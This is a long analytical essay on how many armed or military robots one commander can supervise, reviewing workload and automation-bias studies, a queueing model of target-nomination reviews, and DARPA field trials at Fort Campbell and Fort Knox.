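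The pilots' average score for knowing the state of their drones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. They rated their own workload at 4.2 out of 10 with five drones, 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with fifteen. With five drones, one pilot changed routes to finish the smaller buildings first. With larger fleets he gave up planning and just tried to keep the drones safe. Another said that five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be pushing it, and fifteen he would do only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones and remain aware of the situation. That seems generous, because nearly all of the drop in the awareness score came between five and ten drones.

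The larger fleets nevertheless covered more inspection points. Of the 532 points, five drones covered about 200, ten about 380 and fifteen about 480. An inspection company might reasonably choose fifteen. If an army chose fifteen by looking only at output, its commander would know less about what each machine was doing, and commanders need that knowledge to take the precautions the law requires.

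Teams also change size in a fight, as robots break down or a commander takes over a wounded colleague's robots. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. When the swarm had just shrunk slightly, people tended to find the task at least as hard as when its size had stayed the same. When it suddenly grew by eight, they made more mistakes. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring, so the test provides little evidence about how people would decide what the drones should do next.

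How many robots one person can supervise depends on the person as well as the robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise one simulated robot as it explored tunnels, and found that novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they stepped in. Figures from expert pilots may therefore not hold for an infantry sergeant with a week's training.

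Better displays have had mixed results. In *HORUS* (2025), people who used a mixed-reality display for robot teams reported about the same overall workload as people who steered the robots by remote control (2.43 versus 2.48 out of 5). But the display users sent robots to separate areas, while the remote-control group tended to concentrate on one robot at a time.

### Voice and language models

A soldier under fire has little time for a touch screen, so speech is an obvious alternative. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which speech-recognition software passes spoken commands to a language model small enough to run on a local computer. The model had to pick one of 13 commands and identify the drone or team the speaker meant. With a step that corrects words that sound alike, such as "drone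 too" for "drone two", it got both right in 70 per cent of cases with clear sound and 63 per cent with background noise. Without that step, the figures were 51 and 42 per cent.

The test was deliberately hard, since some commands left out the drone's name. But some errors could be serious, as when the model confused "abort", which sends a drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. The rate of wrongly executed critical commands was 7 per cent with clear sound and 15 per cent in noise. The system is designed to ask the speaker to confirm critical or doubtful commands, which is sensible but adds to the interaction time that speech was meant to reduce. All the voices were synthetic, and none of the commands involved a weapon.

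Other systems let the operator type a request in ordinary language. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), he can write that he needs to check some houses because one might be on fire, and the drones send back the locations and pictures of any incidents. The 255 test missions were simulated without a human operator, so they did not measure workload. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured workload in industrial tasks without robots. People who asked a chatbot for information reported less mental effort than people who looked it up on a dashboard, and were no less accurate overall. They saved time mainly on the simpler tasks.

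These tools mostly speed up giving commands and finding information. Olsen and Wood thought that giving commands took up only a small part of interaction time when one person controls many robots. If a commander spends most of his time working out whether the man in the picture is a fighter, better voice input will not save him much time.

### Orders to a swarm and decisions about strikes

A commander can direct a swarm of eighty robots with the same order as a swarm of eight. Researchers call this "scale invariance". CNAS's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) argued that people would have to control large swarms as a whole, not robot by robot. Some evidence supports the idea. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people who steered a group through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog, rated their workload at 9.7 on a 21-point scale, against 11.9 with direct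 remote control.

Claims about very large groups need more care. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that the system they developed coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This is evidence of the software's capacity, but it doesn't show how many aircraft one person can supervise. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2023 study of whether one person can supervise 100 robots, and say that the limit varies too much with the task for any universal number.

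Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in three experiments that people need group orders to handle large teams, but that these orders make it harder to see and direct any one robot. That may not matter much while the swarm is only moving, but a commander judging a strike needs to know what a particular robot can see.

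The work of deciding on strikes, unlike that of ordering robots to move, depends on how many separate people and objects the software picks out, and only indirectly on the number of robots. If eighty robots search ten times as much ground as eight, they will find roughly ten times as many people who might be fighters. The commander cannot reuse his last decision, because the street and the bystanders are different for each nomination. Five robots watching the same man should produce one nomination, provided the software recognises him as the same man.

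The commander could also order many strikes with one command by telling the swarm to fire at everyone it marks in a certain square. But the commander would then be approving the strikes in advance, and nobody would judge the individual targets. If a person has to judge each target, the work grows with the number of targets.

### A queue of nominations

An invented example shows how quickly a commander can fall behind. Suppose each robot nominates a target every 10 minutes on average, and the commander takes 90 seconds on average to review a nomination carefully. Nominations arrive at random, review times vary at random, and he reviews nominations one at a time in order of arrival. This is the simplest model in the mathematics of queues.

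Each robot takes up 15 per cent of the commander's time (1.5 minutes in every 10). If he is busy for a share *b* of his time, the average wait before he starts a review is 1.5 × *b* / (1 − *b*) minutes.

| Robots | Share of the commander's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 30% | 39 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 2.25 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
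| 7 | 105% | Grows without end |

Going from four robots to six increases the commander's workload by half, from 60 to 90 per cent of his time, but makes nominations wait six times as long. Nominations arrive at random, so they sometimes come in bunches, and he cannot use earlier idle time to review them. At 60 per cent he soon clears the backlog, but at 90 per cent he usually still has one when the next bunch arrives.

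The original fan-out formula gives a higher number for the same figures, between seven and eight robots (600/90 + 1 = 7.7). It assumes that a robot that needs the operator stops and creates no new work until he has dealt with it, whereas the queue model assumes that robots keep searching and nominating targets. If each robot stopped until it had an answer, the queue could never be longer than the team, but the robots would spend much of the fight standing still.

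Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule the commander should have four robots, since five would keep him busy 75 per cent of the time.

Some jobs leave the supervisor far more spare time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) made a similar calculation for one person supervising ten laboratory robots, each of which ran for at least 17 minutes and needed less than a minute of help. That person would be busy 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The calculation extrapolates from a single robot, and according to the paper, such averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot might wait for help.

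The invented example is too pessimistic in some respects. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait with six robots would be half as long, and a sensible commander would review the most urgent nomination first. But the example is also too optimistic, because it ignores the commander's other work, such as using the radio, moving the robots and staying alive. It also leaves out the failure to notice a robot that needs attention, which was the largest source of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Finally, it treats nominations as independent. If all four robots nominate at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes.

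Waiting makes reviews take longer. A picture that is 13 minutes old may show a street that has since filled with people, so the commander has to look again, which delays the reviews after it.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the commander keeps taking 90 seconds per review. If a commander with six robots cuts his reviews to an average of 60 seconds, he is busy 60 per cent of the time and the average wait drops from 13.5 minutes to 1.5. A tired man with a growing list will be tempted to do this, and automation bias makes it easier for him to believe that the shorter reviews are just as good. His superiors could instead assign a second soldier to share the reviews, which would cut the average wait to about 23 seconds without shortening them.

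### Fear, fatigue and the enemy

The people in these studies were in no danger. Xu and colleagues tested their pilots in a quiet meeting room, and the most that Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers could lose was a $50 prize for the best performance. These experiments cannot show whether fear would make a commander rush his reviews or keep him unusually alert, or how he would decide after one of his approvals had killed a child.

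The sessions were also short. Hunt's clips lasted seven seconds, Xu's missions seven minutes, and each of Cummings and Mitchell's test sessions half an hour. A real commander may have been awake since the previous morning and may have spent hours watching nothing happen before six nominations arrive at once. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation both when they are overworked and when they are bored, but half an hour of steady work can hardly test the effect of a long, uneventful night.

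In the simulations, problems arose by chance or because the experimenters had scripted them. An enemy would choose the moment, and might attack in several places at once, knowing that one person had to review everything. He could also use decoys, such as dummies in windows, without having to jam a radio or damage a robot. With four robots, the commander in the example has 40 per cent of his time to spare. Sixteen false targets an hour, at 90 seconds each, would use up all of it, and the queue would then grow without end.

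## Whether people check a machine's choice of target

A commander who reviews every nomination on time protects civilians only if he rejects the mistaken ones. Suppose software nominates 100 people for attack, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors approves attacks on two civilians, and one who catches 30 per cent approves attacks on seven, though the army can truthfully say in both cases that a person approved every strike.

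The share of errors caught is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejected every target would catch every error. The table therefore also counts the fighters.

| What the reviewer does | Civilians approved | Fighters approved | Civilians as a share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of the errors | 7 | 90 | 7% |
| Catches 80% of the errors | 2 | 90 | 2% |
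| Catches 80% of the errors but also rejects a third of the fighters | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| Rejects half of all nominations at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Someone who rejects nominations at random distrusts the software but can't tell its good nominations from its bad ones. He approves strikes on fewer civilians only because he approves fewer strikes. If his superiors made up for the lost strikes by having the software nominate 200 people, he would approve strikes on ten civilians again. Psychologists say people show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice that deserves their trust. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, and it does not necessarily make people better at spotting errors.

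### Soldiers and cadets

The largest recent experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online July 2026), used a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the software's advice reduced the aversion.

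One of the researchers describes what appears to be the same work in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when software did, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though according to the article this is a single study with clear limitations.

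This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they would protect civilians, because a soldier can be warier of software than of a colleague and still approve wrong nominations from both. The effect of explanations also depends on how accurate the nominations are. If the nominations are sound, an explanation that leads to more approvals helps the army. If ten in a hundred are civilians, it could get more civilians killed, unless the details help the reviewer identify them.

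Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure errors. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then keep or change the first answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

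In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. At those rates, if the AI made ten wrong nominations, cadets would switch to about one of them and the public to about two. The total number of mistakes would be higher, because some people were already wrong before the AI agreed with them.

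Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Their own counts make this doubtful. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, five each, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The real rate of unjustified distrust is probably much lower.

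A commander approving a strike must weigh the expected harm to civilians as well as check the target's identity. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice changes that kind of judgement. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a talking robot as their adviser and 21 with a human. They then faced an imaginary war with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (about 4 million).

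The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. None of these changes was an error, because there was no correct answer. The study also had no group that chose again without advice. Still, the result suggests that officers in training can be fairly easily swayed on how many civilians to sacrifice, and that the order of software's recommendations could matter.

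### Students and online volunteers

The most alarming results come from people without military training. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 online volunteers. Participants first saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, which were meant to make them take the mission seriously.

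In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A tick marked four of them as enemies, and a wavy line marked the other four as civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

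When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online volunteers in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in these cases. The volunteers' fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

People had reasons besides carelessness to defer to the robot. They felt only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and never learned which answers were right. The online volunteers also wrongly believed that the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People could not check the robot's answers, because the photograph came back without the symbol. A commander watching live video usually has more information, but if he sees only a shape behind a curtain, he may be hardly better able to check.

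Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is mildly reassuring. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to mislead people into killing than into holding fire.

### What makes people rely on the machine

People who doubt their own judgement are more likely to give way to a machine. Holbrook's students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, against 49 per cent for those who changed it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found the same tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries who did the aircraft task. People who got every practice round right later changed their answer after 18 per cent of the AI's opinions, while those who got none right did so after more than 25 per cent. The AI was sometimes right, so some of these changes were corrections,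 and the figures measure the AI's influence rather than people's errors.

Time pressure probably makes matters worse, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of other difficulties. The harder rounds cut the time from ten seconds to seven, hid one feature of the aircraft completely, and always came after the easier ones. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds. Horowitz and Kahn treat the effects of time pressure and difficulty as settled by earlier research. They also note that this research often studied pilots or used narrow samples, citing among other examples a 2004 paper by Cummings on automation bias in decision aids for urgent tasks.

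A bigger limitation is that the volunteers in the aircraft and missile tasks judged one picture at a time and had no other robots to supervise. The experiments therefore do not show how much more often a commander with a growing queue of decisions would accept the software's answer.

People seem to rely more on AI after a little experience with it and less after a lot. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the AI's advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to 25 per cent at intermediate scores, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a one-day course might make a sergeant trust AI more. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates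 for the highest scores are based on few people. Kahn and colleagues, in their smaller comparison, also found no clear effect of AI background on whether people accepted wrong advice.

Good software can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the army in the opening example improves its software so that only five of every 100 nominations are civilians, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches 30 per cent of them instead of 80. The reviewer would then miss an average of 3.5 civilians, compared with two before the improvement. These numbers are invented too, and a large enough improvement would outweigh the lost attention, but an army that tests only the software would not detect that reviewers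 had become less attentive.

What people are told about the software's reliability also affects whether they follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as tested, while the young public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is well calibrated. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets believed the researchers' description, and they might believe a manufacturer's in the same way.

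A general warning does not seem to help much. Holbrook's robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. People deferred slightly more often to a machine with a more human manner. Online volunteers reversed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent with a talking humanoid.

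Kahn and colleagues point out that staff may trust software more than its accuracy warrants because an army's procedures require it, which would be a failure of the organisation rather than of the operator's psychology. Horowitz and Kahn cite an established practice of defaulting to automated settings as one cause of the 2003 Patriot missile accidents.

### Remedies

One remedy is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they push people to think a problem through. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying it in life-or-death decisions, either by requiring people to deliberate for a time before they see the AI's advice or by showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which forcing reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals with an AI's help.

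But the participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most gave way anyway. Deciding first can't be enough when people are unsure and have nothing to check the answer against. It is also hard to arrange in a robot team. The commander is looking at the man in the doorway because the software nominated him, so the commander knows the software's choice before making his own judgment. An army could avoid this by mixing in pictures of people the software did not nominate, but this would add to the commander's work.

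Another method is to ask the person smaller questions without showing the machine's conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 non-military problems on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw its top two answers scored well above their unaided level where the model was right, but they gained nothing meaningful where it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered only parts of a problem, without seeing the model's answers, avoided its mistakes but scored close to the unaided level whether the model was right or wrong.

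Similarly, a targeting screen could require the commander to enter what the man is holding, which way he is moving and who is near him before it displays the word "hostile". This would probably take longer than pressing one button, and nobody in these experiments tried it on strikes.

Explanations have a mixed record. They made the Israeli personnel less averse to the software, but that doesn't mean the personnel caught more errors. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs get people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

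Training is the most promising remedy for an army, but the evidence for it is indirect. West Point cadets, who study AI and decisions in war, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the cadets also all attended one American academy, did the task three years later, when AI tools were more common, and scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores but say they cannot prove that training made the difference. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers would be a much better test.

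An army could also test its own commanders in an exercise by including a known number of civilians among the nominated targets and counting how many each commander approves. It could then repeat the test with a tired commander or a longer queue to see how much the number rises.

### From volunteers to trained commanders

Results from students and online participants probably exaggerate how often a trained commander would defer to a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three used experts on tasks similar to their real work, and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias used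 experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many of the online workers had no reason to check the AI's advice properly, since they earn more by finishing quickly.

The cadets' results and the Israeli results fit this pattern. A commander who will answer for the deaths he causes has a much stronger reason to check the machine's choice of target than the online volunteers did, whom Holbrook and colleagues paid $4.50. The researchers say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

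Other differences work in the opposite direction. In the aircraft and missile tasks the advice was often wrong, so a careful person had many chances to notice. An army would be unlikely to buy software that made so many mistakes. A real commander might approve fifty correct nominations before the first wrong one, and by then he would have good reason to expect the next to be correct. The cadets took their whole survey in about 12 minutes, in safety. Their answers are little evidence of how someone would decide in the tenth hour of a battle, or in the very brief target reviews that journalists reported from Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues believe were probably misreported.

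Officers' opinions about AI are not a good substitute for such tests. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at US war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but opinions may not predict behavior. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the public, yet they followed its wrong advice less often.

Distrusting a machine can also lead to civilian deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer and shot the plane down. A rule that a person must approve each attack would not have saved the passengers, because people made the mistake. They might have been saved if the software also had to agree, but under such a rule the commander would still have to catch cases in which the software misidentifies a civilian as a fighter.

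None of the aircraft trials tested what happens when the software gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which exists because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The trials therefore do not show how often a commander would overlook a child whom the software had not marked.

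## What field trials of robot teams have shown

Armed forces have also tried robot teams outdoors, where batteries run down, radios fail and wind knocks drones out of the air. Most of what they and their suppliers publish about these trials is publicity. The main exception comes from a trial at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in November 2021, in which researchers attached sensors to the person in charge.

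### The swarm at Fort Campbell

The trial was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) says the programme aimed to equip future small infantry units with large teams of aerial and ground robots. Two groups of contractors built swarms for OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the people who commanded one of these swarms in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The researchers' employers, Oregon State University and the company SIFT, had both helped to build that swarm.

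The commander worked in a building out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the mock town outside. The robots went out in phases planned beforehand, usually to look over the buildings first and then to act on what they had found. The commander started each phase and added orders, such as to watch a particular building. Software could choose which robots to send, and each robot planned its own route. The robots were small and cost between $750 and $3,900 each.

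Two people who had worked on the system since October 2017 took turns as commander. The researchers collected data in twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because rain had forced the team indoors. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload.

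Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. They were spread over eight of the twelve shifts. Adams and colleagues give the figure as 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. They answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says "Absolutely".

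### How many people and how many robots

The single commander had a lot of help. Colleagues changed the drones' batteries, watched for accidents, ran the software that passed on orders, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived robots the mock enemy had disabled. Another team member told the commander which plan and orders to issue. An infantry platoon could not spare so many people.

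The figure of a hundred robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November the team set out 91 real robots for a visit by senior guests, and 74 of them took part at some point in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander used 103 different machines in all. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so probably far fewer than 103 were working at any one moment. The next day, more than 100 robots had orders at the same time, but all were simulated.

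Most of the robots were drones, which made up 81 of the 91 real machines on 16 November. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research people's workload rose with the number of ground robots, which have to get past kerbs and other barriers, whereas drones often meet fewer obstacles. The trial is therefore better evidence about a hundred drones over a town than about a hundred ground robots in its streets.

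*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on another OFFSET system, also examines whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles at the same exercise. Neither swarm's commander had to show that they could judge what each machine had found.

### What overloaded the commanders

The shift-by-shift figures do not show the most overload with the biggest fleets, as we would expect if every extra robot added to the commander's work. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's counts, and A and B are the two commanders.

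| Shift | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | A | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 18 November, afternoon | A, sharing with B | 140 real, later 50 simulated as well | 0% (A only) |

Commander A was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated robots than with about 90 real ones three days later. The comparison is rough because the researchers had no recording of the commander's voice on 11 November and used an average instead. Even so, fleet size was not the main cause of the overload.

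The commanders complained about having to choose robots one by one. Commander A felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to allocate them. On one shift, that commander had to pick only the simulated drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. The laboratory studies of fan-out likewise found that group orders save work only when nobody needs a particular robot.

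Commander B's haste made things worse during the visit on 16 November. The commander tried to get as many robots as possible into the air and stepped in early when they blocked one another, instead of letting them sort it out. In those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. Brown and Adams (2023) analysed these traffic jams, which stopped robots from carrying out their orders, in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*.

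The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, while the mobile network linking the robots kept failing. The team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated robots, so the commander was struggling with faulty equipment rather than a large swarm. A commander who spent 90 seconds on each nominated target could have reviewed almost three in that time.

The average of 3.1 per cent is less reassuring than it seems, because overload came in bursts, often when something had gone wrong. In a fight, armed robots are likely to need a decision at those same moments. A commander who is overloaded for only 3 per cent of a patrol may be overloaded during the few minutes when the robots meet people.

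When two commanders shared control on 18 November, Commander A said the work had become lighter, but Commander B said it had become heavier. The two had to keep telling each other what they were doing, and B could not always tell whose order had caused something near the boundary between their areas. A second soldier would halve the load if tasks formed a simple queue, but probably not in practice.

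### How far to trust the workload figures

The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure the commander's visual workload, which they expected to be a main part of the total workload. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average of the good ones.

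Other errors may have made the estimate of overload too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly mistook for physical effort, so some of the overload on the day of the visit may have been nerves. The commanders also felt less busy than the software estimated, rating themselves at 33 out of 100 on average, compared with the software's 47. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3.1 per cent.

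Both commanders had built the system and practised on it for years, so their performance also gives little evidence of how a newly trained sergeant would manage. The working conditions, though, were more realistic than those in the laboratory. Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, the team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and the command room was often colder than the air outside. Commander B reported a good amount of physical fatigue towards the end of the longest shifts but did not think it affected the work.

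### Printed codes instead of people

No robot at Fort Campbell made a lethal decision. DARPA put up printed square codes around the town to stand for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and people to be captured. A robot read each code with its camera and looked up the meaning in a table. To "neutralise" a hostile fighter, a robot had to get close enough to the code to exchange a Bluetooth signal with a device there. Some codes required several robots at once, and some could disable a robot first.

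Because of the codes, neither the software nor the commander had to work out from a person's clothes or behaviour whether he was a fighter, which is the problem that worries Sharkey most. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, a 2022 paper on a simulator used in the programme, describes a display that listed what each detected code stood for, such as "civilian" or "medic". DARPA had a sensible reason to use codes, since they let the contractors concentrate on making the swarm bigger, but the trial therefore provides no evidence on whether the software or the commander could tell fighters from civilians without them.

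Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors or need to show the commander how certain each identification was, and that either could add to the workload. They also report that in earlier exercises the team found live video not very useful outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots were often out of contact. Robots inside buildings had no contact at all.

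The video problems may matter more for human control than any of the workload figures. The commanders at Fort Campbell saw icons on a model town. They could send a drone to look at a roof with that information, but it would not have been enough to decide whether to kill a person standing there. Better cameras and radios would help, but each extra video feed would also take some of the commander's attention.

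### Four robots at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026 DARPA demonstrated a much smaller team, this time with a mock strike. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that US European Command asked for the demonstration to learn whether robots could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces without exposing soldiers.

An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and sent four driverless vehicles to search part of a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. Three of the four vehicles carried drones, which in a real fight could have scouted or attacked.

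The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve the attack, so the operator was in the loop by the definitions used so far. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory of DARPA as saying that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

It is less clear what the operator saw. According to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish account based on an Army article, a person received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. The better screen in the village example had the same weakness. At Fort Knox a drone could have flown closer for another look, which would help if the operator thought to ask and had time to wait.

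The demonstration shows that an army can automate movement and detection and still leave the decision to fire to a person, as Sharkey's critics argue. It is weak evidence that the person would catch a mistake, since the reports describe a single strike, on a range with no civilians, in front of about two dozen official visitors. OKDiario mentions several operators watching from a room, so one person may not have managed the four vehicles alone. DARPA planned another test, with serving soldiers, for December 2026.

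Driving is the robots' best-tested capability. The vehicles came from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road self-driving. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes software that can drive at speed over open country without satellite navigation, developed over four years of experiments with Army and Marine units. In October 2025, Army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle in a breaching exercise at Fort Hood, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026).

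### The Orchestrator and other demonstrations

The Pentagon is seeking software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a competition for it in January 2026, with awards of up to $100 million. Each drone currently needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The software would turn spoken or typed plain English into detailed commands, so in theory a service member without special training could direct a group of drones.

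The trial at Fort Campbell can't support that hope, because its commanders had four years' experience with the system and still had trouble when they needed particular robots. Plain-language orders can also be ambiguous. An officer who says "clear the street" might mean that the robots should search it, move people out of it, or attack anyone in it. DIU wants orders to state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. This would remove some of the ambiguity if a hurried commander remembered to include them all.

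The competition runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload, and that the Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. The results could be the best evidence since OFFSET, especially if they include operators' mistakes.

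The evidence so far consists mostly of statements of intent. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes a Navy SEAL who helps to run the Pentagon's drone effort as saying that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". That could describe an operator who approves every strike, or one who approves a whole attack in advance and watches the robots carry it out.

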